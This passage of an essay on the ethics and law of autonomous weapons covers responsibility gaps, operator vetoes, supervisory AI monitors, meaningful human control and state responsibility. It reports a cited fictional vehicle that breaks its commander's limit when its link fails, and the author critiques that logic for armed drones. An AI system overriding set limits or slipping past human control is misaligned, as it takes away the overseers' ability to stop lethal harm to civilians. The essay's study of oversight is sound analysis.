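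Consent would make the arrangement less unfair to the officer. It would also partly satisfy Sparrow, who writes that someone should "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for each decision to kill. An officer who had volunteered could explain the attack to the families, resign or arrange compensation. But consent does not make anyone guilty, so punishing a volunteer who did nothing wrong for the deaths in the truck would still mean punishing an innocent person, although one who had agreed to it. Soldiers may also find it hard to refuse when a superior asks them to volunteer.

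### Whether a gap exists, and whether it matters

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects the whole argument as flawed and contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the American security studies centre DKI APCSS, rejects the argument on more practical grounds. It argues that human decisions in battle have always been opaque because they depend on fear, memory and poor information. An AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected, giving investigators the evidence they need to hold a commander to account.

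Records like these would be very useful after the attack on the truck, but they don't refute Sparrow's argument, because evidence helps to find a guilty person only if there is one. In his example there is no doubt about what the aircraft did or why, but it is still hard to say whom to punish.

Few critics defend putting the machine on trial, though The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* explores the idea. Sparrow argues that a robot that could really suffer would be a moral person. We would then have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, and armies would lose one of their main reasons for building it.

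Simpson and Müller think that a smaller gap does exist but can be acceptable. They compare weapons to bridges. A flood expected once in 300 years may still destroy a bridge built to the required standard. If a stronger bridge would have wasted resources, nobody is to blame for the resulting deaths. Similarly, regulators could set a reliability standard for autonomous weapons that permitted, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. Nobody would be to blame for the failures that a justified standard allowed, although someone might still owe compensation.

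What matters, in their view, is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They illustrate this with a population of 20 million in which everyone has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 people can expect to die. Three policies would reduce the number:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| Sacrifice some for others | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
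| Help everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

The policy with 11 expected deaths is unfair despite the lives it saves, because it makes a million people five times more likely to die than before. The policy with 10 leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller say that autonomous weapons can resemble the second policy, because a state removes its own soldiers from danger and civilians on the other side also become safer than if humans did the fighting. They permit the weapons only if this is true and the risk to those civilians is as low as the technology allows.

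They expect some autonomous weapons to meet these requirements, but they call it a "deep and difficult question" whether the risk to civilians is likely to be higher or lower than with all-human armies. The answer depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate per attack. If a drone kills civilians half as often per attack as a human pilot, but the state launches three times as many attacks because drones are cheap and put no pilot in danger, the risk to civilians rises by 50%.

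Their argument does show that Sparrow's first premise is very demanding. People accept bridges, medicines and even artillery knowing that some deaths will be nobody's fault. It would be strange to reject a weapon that halved civilian deaths just because nobody was to blame for the rest. But a government could easily abuse this reasoning by calling every mistaken attack a permitted failure, so someone independent would have to set the standard for permitted failures and check that it was met.

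### Whether a human with a veto fills the empty place

Sparrow concedes that a rule requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. He doubts the rule would last, because combat is getting faster, enemies attack communication links, and once one country has weapons that work without supervision, others will have a strong incentive to follow. His concession does not fully cover the drone, whose operator can veto attacks but doesn't approve them.

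There is still a good case that the veto is enough. The operator can see the truck, which the commander could not see at launch. An operator with a clear picture, enough time and a working link knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives, which is what Matthias requires for responsibility. If that operator sees families in the truck and does nothing, somebody is plainly to blame. Miller calls the power to override a form of "meta control", and holds people morally responsible if they fail to use it when they should.

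Who is responsible, and for what, depends on what the human can judge. If people have the time and information to assess every attack, Miller regards the analysts, operators and commanders as jointly responsible. His second case is a warship under attack from a squadron of aircraft, with no civilians nearby. Nobody on board can assess each aircraft separately, but someone can decide whether to start or stop the automatic defence, and is responsible for that decision. He also describes a suicide bomber about to destroy much of a city. A human could press the override button but would have no time to make an informed judgement, so responsibility lies with the commanders who chose to deploy the autonomous weapon.

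An operator with four seconds to assess a truck has little more chance to judge than the operator facing the suicide bomber, but a supply truck poses no comparable emergency. Miller thinks a weapon that requires human approval is better wherever it can do the job. By his reasoning, a commander who allowed only a four-second veto when there was time to require approval is much more responsible than the operator.

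The case against the veto starts with the operator, who can't study every vehicle and looks mainly where the supervisory AI directs attention. Sparrow foresaw this problem with fighter pilots, whose computers turn radar data into icons that mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. He asks whether we can still blame the pilot who fires if the icon is wrong. The same question arises about the operator if the supervisory AI gives no warning about the truck. The candidates for responsibility for the missing warning are again the programmers, the commander and a machine, and adding a third AI to monitor the second would raise the same problem again.

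Matthias also doubts that a human can supervise such machines at all. Supervision fails if the machine has better information than the human or acts too quickly, and these are often the reasons for using it. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and remarks that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

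These two answers are right about different deaths. In the example of 1,000 attack decisions, most of the unlawful attacks that went ahead came with a warning when the supervisor was the better one, but most did not when it shared the weapon's blind spots. The veto can make an operator responsible for some of the attacks that came with a warning. For the other attacks, the remaining candidates are the people who launched the drone and relied on its supervisor, and we have to ask whether they acted reasonably in doing so.

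People decide to rely on each machine, so adding more machines doesn't make it impossible to say who is responsible. A supervisor that can only warn, block or withdraw also doesn't choose anyone to kill. But it can give the commander a better excuse. A commander might send the drone over a busier road because they expect the supervisor to catch its mistakes. If thorough tests supported that expectation, the excuse is a good one, and nobody may be at fault for a death that would otherwise have been the commander's fault.

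### The moral crumple zone

A veto could also lead people to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on a substitute reading that misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

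Elish makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Later, the stall became so extreme that the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the stall alarm. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the alarm started again. Elish doesn't claim that the crew were blameless, and she notes that they had enough time and knowledge to recover at first. She objects that the public account focused on them and played down the design and training that had prepared them so badly.

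The rules for certifying autopilots encourage blaming the human operator. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if people are bad at taking over in an emergency. Something similar could happen with the drone. If its specification requires a warning and a chance to veto, an AI supervisor that displays a warning for four seconds has worked as specified, and the operator is the only part of the system that can have failed.

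Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, the facts emerged slowly, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, especially if the operator could see that something was wrong. An operator who received no warning about the truck is in much the same position as those technicians. One who had four seconds of warning is more likely to be blamed unfairly, because people will forget how short the warning was.

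Elish chose a few well-known accidents, so her work shows that this can happen but not how often. Experiments on how people assign blame bear on that question. Still, her argument shows a serious weakness in the proposed remedy. Sparrow worried that an army would avoid the gap by unfairly punishing the commander. If the weapon has an override, the army can instead unfairly punish the operator, who has less power over how the army uses the weapon.

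The army could keep the override from creating a crumple zone by limiting the operator's duty to what an operator can actually do. If trials showed that competent operators needed 20 seconds to judge a truck, the army could make it a rule that any attack allowing less time counts as the commander's decision. Commanders would then have a reason to ask, before launching the drone, how long its warnings last.

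## What meaningful human control requires

An army that holds operators responsible only for what they can actually do must still decide how much they should be able to do. Many people who want to regulate autonomous weapons answer with the phrase "meaningful human control". T. K. Adams used it in a 2001 article on robotic warfare. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate. From 2013 the group published papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

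The word "meaningful" rules out some arrangements in which a human is formally in charge. Article 36 gave the example of a person "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer". This person must act for an attack to happen, but may have no idea what the target is. The phrase "meaningful human control" leaves open what more the person needs, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think this vagueness helped make it popular with governments that disagreed about almost everything else.

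### Tracking and tracing

The standard philosophical account comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) summarise its two conditions in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. A system is under meaningful human control if it tracks the relevant human reasons and its outcomes trace back to a human who understood its capabilities.

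Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the reasons change. A commander has a reason to attack a truck full of ammunition and a decisive reason not to attack one full of families. The drone attacked the families because their truck looked like an army truck, so it was responding to the truck's appearance rather than to those reasons. If the operator had seen the families and cancelled the attack, the drone and operator together would have tracked the reasons, even though the drone alone did not.

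A system can track human reasons even when nobody is watching it. For example, a ship's defence system that fires only at incoming missiles, far out at sea, may do exactly what its captain would want. But a veto does little to make a system track human reasons if the operator has only four seconds and a blurred image to go on.

Tracing requires a person who understood what the drone could and could not do. A commander who had read that the supervisory AI missed half of the drone's mistakes would meet this condition. An officer who signed for the drone without reading anything would not, although the army might discipline that officer for negligence.

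Either condition, tracking or tracing, can be met without the other. If the commander launches the drone knowing that it cannot tell refugees' trucks from army trucks, and civilians die, tracking has failed but the commander is plainly to blame. Now suppose the drone tells trucks apart very well, but its developer has kept the test results secret, so nobody in the army knows when it is likely to fail. Fewer civilians will die, but tracing fails when some do, because nobody in the army understood the risk. Tracing does more than tracking to close the responsibility gap, although tracking does more to protect civilians.

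### Three jobs for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the main objections to autonomous weapons and ask what a human would have to do to meet them. They conclude that human control is meaningful only if it does three jobs:

- It works as a fail-safe, which prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm to them.
- It secures the legal conditions for holding someone responsible if the weapon breaks international law.
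- It ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This includes decisions about enemy soldiers.

The drone's operator could be a good fail-safe if warnings came early enough, and could also be answerable for ignoring a clear warning. It is harder for an operator with only a veto to act as the moral agent. Canceling the attack is a human decision to spare the people in the truck, but if the operator does nothing, the drone attacks the target it selected, and perhaps nobody has decided that those people should die.

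A supervisory AI can help with the first job, since it may catch mistakes that a tired operator would miss. It can't do the other two, because nobody can put it on trial and it isn't a moral agent. But it could help the operator do them by giving earlier and clearer warnings.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also set conditions for the quality of control. Soldiers need training in how the weapon fails and in how to avoid trusting it too much. The weapon must present its data in a form people can understand and be able to explain why it proposes an attack. A warning that reads "confidence 62%" would do little for the operator, whereas one that highlighted mattresses tied to the truck's roof could be very useful. In 2019, they judged that deep neural networks mostly could not meet these conditions, and that a weapon that fails them is incompatible with meaningful human control. By that standard, a drone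 with an unexplained neural network would fail whether or not its operator had a veto.

### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to say how much control a particular weapon needs. The last column below is an addition to their scale.

| Level | Who selects the target | What the human does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human | Selects the target and starts the attack | No attack |
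| 2 | A human, from a program's suggestions | Chooses which target to attack | No attack |
| 3 | A program | Approves each attack | No attack |
| 4 | A program | Supervises and can abort | The attack goes ahead |
| 5 | A program | Sets the mission's goals beforehand | The attack goes ahead |

The drone is at level 4. At level 3, a jammed link or an operator who needed more than four seconds would have prevented the attack, and the nine people in the truck would have lived.

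Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, publishes a case against level 4. One common objection to this level is that faster weapons will reduce the veto to a formality. Another, which needs to be tested by experiment, is that people may trust a machine too readily when their only task is to override it. Level 4 also raises a legal difficulty, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. At this level the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time, so an operator who is still in doubt when the time runs out has in effect allowed it.

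Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, level 3 might be enough if planners had already chosen the target, or if the weapon operated in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. They would accept level 4 only for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. They reject level 5 unless the limits on time and area are so tight that each targeting decision is really the human's.

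Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of levels 1 and 2. The drone loiters, relies on learned recognition, and attacks trucks on a road that civilians may use. Under these rules it would need level 1 or 2, which would mean it was no longer an autonomous weapon. An override therefore doesn't make the drone acceptable to Amoroso and Tamburrini, however well the override works.

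Their strictness has a precedent in the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator marks out. An early version worked only this way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. The drone's search zone is also a kill box, where the drone can wait for trucks that nobody had seen at launch. By contrast, Amoroso and Tamburrini assign level 1 to a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a human chose those tanks.

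A supervisory AI could increase human control over some attacks by blocking those it flagged until the operator approved them. Flagged attacks would move to level 3, and the others would stay at level 4. In the earlier example of 1,000 attack decisions, the better supervisor flagged 67, which a human would have to approve. The other 933 would still go ahead unless somebody objected, including the 2 unlawful attacks that the supervisor missed.

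### Command instead of control

The Dutch government has defended a much looser standard, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for a target that planners have already located. They object to it for weapons that search for targets among civilians, because the state still has a duty of care to those civilians after launch but has given up its means of fulfilling it.

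Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think control is the wrong goal. They define control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and argue that this is micromanagement that wastes the advantages of autonomy. Such oversight also depends on communication links that an enemy will try to cut. They note that the CCW's expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

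Their alternative builds on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits on risk, and leaves them to work out how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues would treat capable machines similarly. They acknowledge that commander and machine cannot trust each other as soldiers do, but think a commander can gain justified confidence in a machine through testing and joint training.

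Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report any change of route that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, finds that its message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it partway through. They present this as good mission command, since the vehicle broke a limit to do what the commander intended.

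This is sensible for an ambulance, but an armed drone following the same logic might leave its search zone to chase a truck because the link was down and the commander wanted to cut off the enemy's supplies. In AULA, a lost link never gives the weapon more authority than it had at launch. That is a much better rule for weapons, because a commander who could approve a detour afterwards still couldn't undo a death.

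Hepworth and colleagues also reject the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that people always decide to deploy a system, so "a chain of responsibility is always present", and that military doctrine can hold the unit as a whole to account. The chain shows that humans were involved, but each of them may have acted reasonably. Holding a unit accountable could help victims' families get an explanation or compensation, but a court can't send a unit to prison. Mission command among humans also relies on subordinates who answer for how they use their freedom, which a drone can't do.

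### Advance control directives

Hepworth and colleagues credit the term "meaningful human command" to the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, who used it somewhat differently. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) starts from the problem that some weapons act too fast for a human to follow, while others do nothing for so long that their supervisors stop paying attention. In both cases, the best time to think carefully may be before launch.

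Devitt models the advance control directive on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. In an advance control directive, a commander records what an autonomous system may and may not do when nobody can intervene. The commander prepares it with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones. The document would describe the system and the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records the system must keep. It would also separate the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from the behaviour the commander authorises.

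A directive for the drone might forbid attacks on trucks travelling with cars, or on any truck if refugees had used the road that day. In a similar example from Devitt, a sensor reports with 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. That figure describes how well the object matches the system's model, and fog could make the system mistake every vehicle for a truck. A commander who had seen this happen in simulation could forbid attacks in fog. If that commander left the rule out, investigators would have good evidence of what the commander knew.

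The medical comparison also gives reasons for caution. Devitt reports ample evidence that care directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in unplanned ways. She answers that a machine can be limited to a small set of functions and won't change its mind. But the battlefield can still change, as when refugees turn onto a road that was empty at launch. Patients also make decisions about their own lives, whereas a commander's directive endangers people who never agreed to it.

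Devitt holds that commanders who sign an authorisation are responsible for it only if they had adequate information, the same test that applies to a patient's consent. A commander who received only part of the evidence, chosen to serve another person's agenda, did not freely authorise what followed.

### The freedom not to shoot

Most of these proposals aim to prevent unlawful attacks or to identify who is accountable for them. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) set responsibility aside and suppose that autonomous weapons obey the law at least as well as humans do. They still object to using these weapons without meaningful human control.

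They argue that IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who quotes George Orwell's account of fighting in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell didn't feel like shooting a man who looked so much like himself.

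A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired. Widespread use of such weapons could therefore make war deadlier without anyone breaking the law. Shany and Shereshevsky also think that human dignity depends on the possibility that someone will choose differently, even on a whim. Valuing the choice itself, and not only its merciful results, helps them answer the objection that human soldiers can be cruel as well as kind.

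They count a human on the loop as having control, so the drone's operator could satisfy them. But a supervisory AI that looks for unlawful attacks does little to protect the operator's freedom to hold fire on lawful targets. In the example of 1,000 decisions, 931 lawful attacks went ahead without a warning. Some of those targets might have been like Orwell's soldier, and an operator who looked only at flagged attacks would never have seen them. To have that freedom, the operator must be able to look at lawful targets too, which takes far more time.

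Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. It would also weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back as humans do, although the two see few signs that states plan to build them. Orwell's restraint saved one soldier, and a government would need a very strong reason to preserve the chance of such restraint if many civilians would die as a result. The objection is more persuasive where a human could decide without putting anyone in greater danger, as may well be true of an attack on a supply truck far behind the front.

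### A score for the drone

Nayak and colleagues try to turn meaningful human control into a number. They designed their function for cyber weapons that states use, so applying it to an armed drone goes beyond what they tested. It gives a weapon between 0 and 1 for each of five qualities and adds them up with weights:

$$\text{score} = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A$$

The letters stand for understanding, prediction, override, time and audit. Override has the largest weight, partly because the European Union's AI Act and ICRC guidance both stress the ability to stop a system. An override that works continuously scores 1, and one that depends on a link that may be unavailable scores 0.5.

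| Quality | The drone | Mark | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The army knows its capabilities but hasn't studied how drone and supervisor fail together | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Prediction | The commander knows the type of target and the area, but not which trucks | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Override | The operator can cancel unless the link is jammed | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Time | The operator has four seconds | 0 | 0 |
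| Audit | Investigators outside the unit can read a full log | 1 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | 0.500 |

The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. With Nayak and colleagues' settings, it is $0.7\pi + 0.28$, where $\pi$ is the highest such chance among the targets. If $\pi$ is 0.5, the pass mark is 0.63 and the drone fails.

With a link that never failed, the drone would score 0.65 and pass, although the operator would still have only four seconds. With hours of warning but no override, the score would be 0.45, and again nobody could stop the attack in practice. The operator needs both an override and time to use it, but a weighted sum lets one make up for the other. Nayak and colleagues partly correct for this by also requiring a minimum for each quality. The drone with the perfect link would then fail because it doesn't meet the minimum for time.

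Nayak and colleagues chose the weights and call them illustrative. Changing the weights changes both the score and the pass mark. If override counted for 0.15 and the other weights grew in proportion, the drone with the perfect link would score 0.575 against a pass mark of 0.565. If override counted for 0.45, it would score 0.725 against 0.695. It passes narrowly each time, so the marks matter more here than the weights. With the original weights, a mark of 0.4 instead of 0.5 for understanding would make it fail. Such marks are open to dispute. Nayak and colleagues gave an imaginary, well-governed cyber defence system a score of 0.91, above its pass mark of 0.875. When they had three copies of a language model mark the same system, its scores were all between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed.

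The questions behind the score are more useful than the total. They show, for instance, that the army could improve the drone by having its AI supervisor warn the operator when the drone starts to follow a truck, rather than just before it fires. Because time has a weight of only 0.10, a few extra minutes would barely change the total, but they could determine whether the operator notices the families.

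Nayak and colleagues would also give the score legal force. Under their proposed treaty language, a state is responsible for the harm its autonomous cyber weapon causes, whether or not a human took part in the targeting decision. To avoid responsibility, the state must show both that the weapon passed the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. If the same rule covered armed drones, a state could argue that striking a truck full of civilians was outside the drone's limits, but it would still be responsible if the drone scored 0.50 on a road used by refugees, because that score would not pass the threshold.

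## The legal responsibility of states

Nayak and colleagues' treaty language would add to existing rules. Suppose the nine people who died in the truck were citizens of the enemy state, and their government brings a claim against the state that launched the drone. That government must show that the conduct was the launching state's own and that it breached one of that state's legal obligations.

Both conditions come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law, which binds every state (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

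### Whose conduct it was

Article 4 treats the conduct of any organ of a state, including its army, as the state's own conduct. The officer who launched the drone therefore acted as the state. Under Article 7, this remains true when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. If headquarters had banned attacks on that road and the officer launched the drone anyway, the state would still be responsible for the launch. In war, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to the conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

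Article 8 covers people outside the state's organs who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Such a link is much harder to prove. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required "effective control". Nayak and colleagues note that financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole did not meet that test.

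If Article 8 applied to the drone, the state would have a good defence, because it chose a search zone and a type of target but did not direct the attack on this truck. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that Article 8 is the wrong rule for a weapon that a state's own forces deploy. Under Article 4, it does not matter who or what carried out the individual action. The paper is about cyber weapons, but its reasoning applies equally well to an armed drone.

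The main objection is that these rules refer to persons, which supports the doubts about attribution in Mako's Lieber Institute article. Bo and colleagues confirm that only human acts and omissions trigger state responsibility, and add that the law does not define what kind of human conduct is enough when the outcome also depends on a machine. The deploying state's lawyers might therefore accept that the launch was the state's conduct but argue that the choice of the truck was nobody's conduct.

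This argument is weak as a point about attribution. The drone is army equipment, like a shell that the wind carries off course, so nobody has to treat it as a person or an agent. Launching it and failing to cancel the attack were both human conduct. But the argument still means that the claimant has to find the breach in something people did or failed to do, which can be hard.

The claimant does not have to name those people. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The court said it did not need to decide exactly who had fired, because Russia was responsible for both its own forces and the armed separatists (quoted in Dhaka Stream). *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025) explains that the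 court applied Article 4 to the separatists as well, since they depended completely on Russian support.

A state that gave its drones to a militia might be responsible for the attacks in the same way if the militia depended on it completely. If the militia were more independent, the claimant would have to meet the test in Article 8. A state that sold the drones to another government would be responsible if it knowingly assisted unlawful attacks, though lawyers disagree about whether it must also have intended to help.

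A private company may well build the supervisory AI. Bo and colleagues explain that a developer's conduct is attributable to the state only if the developer acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. If the company's engineers secretly made the supervisor less sensitive, the state might not be responsible for that, but it would still be responsible for its decision to rely on the supervisor without testing it.

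### When a mistake is a breach

Under the Articles, whether a state must have been at fault depends on the particular rule it is accused of breaking. Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians "the object of attack". Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers read this as covering only deliberate attacks. On that reading, the drone's attack would not break the rule, because the commander meant to hit army trucks. A reckless attack, by someone who does not care whether the target is civilian, could still break the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The proportionality rule is unlikely to help the claimant, because a commander who believed there were no civilians on the road expected little or no harm to them.

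The claimant's best argument is usually that the state breached its duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible, meaning practicable or practically possible, to verify that a target is military. One common test compares the attacker's conduct with what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, although lawyers dispute the details. Hitting the wrong target does not by itself breach this duty, so the claimant must also show that the state failed to do something it reasonably could have done.

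Governments disagree about legal responsibility for malfunctions. In the CCW's expert group, the United States has argued that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" that their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunction. The two positions may be closer than they seem, since the Swiss statement does not claim that every malfunction is an unlawful act.

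The MH17 judgment shows how a court may treat an honest mistake. The court said in its statement that whoever fired the missile most likely believed the airliner was a military aircraft. It also accepted Dutch evidence that the launcher vehicle, working alone, could not distinguish military from civilian aircraft. The aviation news site FlightGlobal quotes the court's finding that using the launcher in isolation would breach IHL "unless other measures were taken to accurately identify the potential target". Russia had taken none. Khachatryan writes that the court considered mistakes very common in war, and that the decisive question for it was whether the attacker had taken all feasible precautions.

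A drone that cannot reliably tell army trucks from other trucks poses much the same legal problem as that launcher. A supervisory AI could be the extra measure that makes using the drone lawful, but only if it correctly identifies the trucks that the drone misidentifies. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes would add little, like a second launcher crew watching the same radar. The cases differ in that Russia took no measures, whereas the state in the drone case took some, and a court would have to decide whether they were enough.

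### Weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine, before it uses a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. Bo and colleagues note that this duty is not part of customary law, so it does not bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States.

These reviews have few, if any, agreed standards. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and think nobody can answer this in the abstract. To see why, suppose the drone misidentifies 5% of army trucks and 5% of civilian vehicles, attacks everything it labels as military, and meets 1,000 vehicles.

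| Traffic on the road | Army trucks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 army trucks, 50 civilian vehicles | 902.5 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| 50 army trucks, 950 civilian vehicles | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |

The same drone is very accurate on one road and disastrously inaccurate on the other, so a review that approved it without specifying the kind of traffic would be almost useless.

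If the state relies on the supervisory AI to make the drone lawful, the review should cover both together. Bo and colleagues report some agreement that a state needs to review a weapon again after any modification that changes its behaviour in ways relevant to IHL, though it is unclear how to identify such a change. An update that reduced the supervisor's false alarms would probably require a new review, because the supervisor might also miss more civilians.

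Skipping the review would be a breach even if the drone never killed anyone. But according to Bo and colleagues, states rarely bring claims over a missing review alone, because it does not in itself injure another state. States also do not have to publish their review findings. In the truck case, a review would matter mainly as evidence of what the state knew. Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers could list a weapon's possible failures during development. If that list included mistaking farm lorries for army trucks, the state would struggle to call the nine deaths an unforeseeable accident.

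### The duty to cancel an attack

The override matters most under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A state can act on what it learns after launch only if it has an override and a working link to the drone. If it has both, failing to use them may itself be a breach.

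The article does not specify to whom the mistake must be apparent. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the duty to cover only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel. The drone's operator has the authority, but four seconds may be too short to make cancelling a practical possibility.

A warning from the supervisor does not necessarily make the mistake apparent either. In the earlier example of 1,000 attack decisions, only 18 of the better supervisor's 67 warnings were correct. A warning therefore raised the chance that an attack was unlawful from 2% to about 27%. An operator who knew this could reasonably think the truck was probably military. But a 27% chance also seems like a serious doubt and may be enough to trigger the presumption of civilian status, although lawyers have not agreed on the threshold. The state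 would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible if the drone could have followed the truck for another minute while someone checked.

Suppose the supervisor detected the families, but jamming kept its warning from reaching anyone. The claimant could argue that the state knew because its own system had the information. That argument is strained, because the word "apparent" suggests that the mistake was apparent to a person. A stronger argument is that the state should have set the supervisor to block any flagged attack until a human answered.

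Lawyers disagree about whether the law on precautions extends back to such design choices. Additional Protocol I defines an attack but does not specify when one begins or ends. Bo and colleagues report that lawyers who favour the broader reading cite the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. That duty applies to military operations in general, so it could cover programming the drone as well as the attack.

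Diplomats have started to describe what an override should do. An April 2026 summary by the chair of the CCW's expert group calls on states to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner". The lawyer Elliot Winter, who quotes the summary in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, thinks it neglects how far an operator should be able to intervene. Proposals range from letting operators cancel or suspend attacks to requiring direct human control "at all times". The drone's override would satisfy the weakest of these proposals while the link worked, but a court might doubt that four seconds was timely.

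### What the state knew as a whole

A state can be at fault even when none of its officers is. Suppose an intelligence officer knew that refugees used the road, an engineer knew that the AI supervisor mistook farm lorries for army trucks, and the commander knew neither. Each may have done their job properly. Bo and colleagues describe state responsibility as collective, under which states have to organise their chain of command so that it can comply with the law. On this view, the state could be in breach for failing to bring the two pieces of information together, although there is no agreement yet on what a proper chain of command for autonomous weapons looks like.

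A supervisory AI gives the state more information, including test results and a log of every warning. If the logs from two earlier flights showed the supervisor missing the same kind of truck, a third such mistake would be much easier to foresee. The supervisor also gives the state more ways to act, since officers can slow the drone down, block flagged attacks or send fewer drones than one operator can watch.

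A government that tried to reduce its legal risk by not having a supervisor, or by not reading the supervisor's logs, could end up increasing it. If a cheap and effective supervisor were available, leaving it out could be a failure to take a feasible precaution. Refusing to read the logs would look like indifference to civilians. But IHL doesn't clearly require a state to buy the best equipment available, and a poor state could reasonably argue that it could not afford a supervisor.

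The supervisor can also help the state's defence. If independent tests showed that it caught nearly all of the drone's mistakes, and the operator had enough time to respond, a court might well decide that the state had taken all feasible precautions and that the attack on the truck was therefore a lawful mistake.

### Who holds the evidence

Supervision creates a great deal of useful evidence, but the deploying state would hold nearly all of it. That state would have the video, the supervisor's log and the test results, some of which may be classified, while the claimant would probably have only the burnt truck, some fragments of the drone and a few witnesses.

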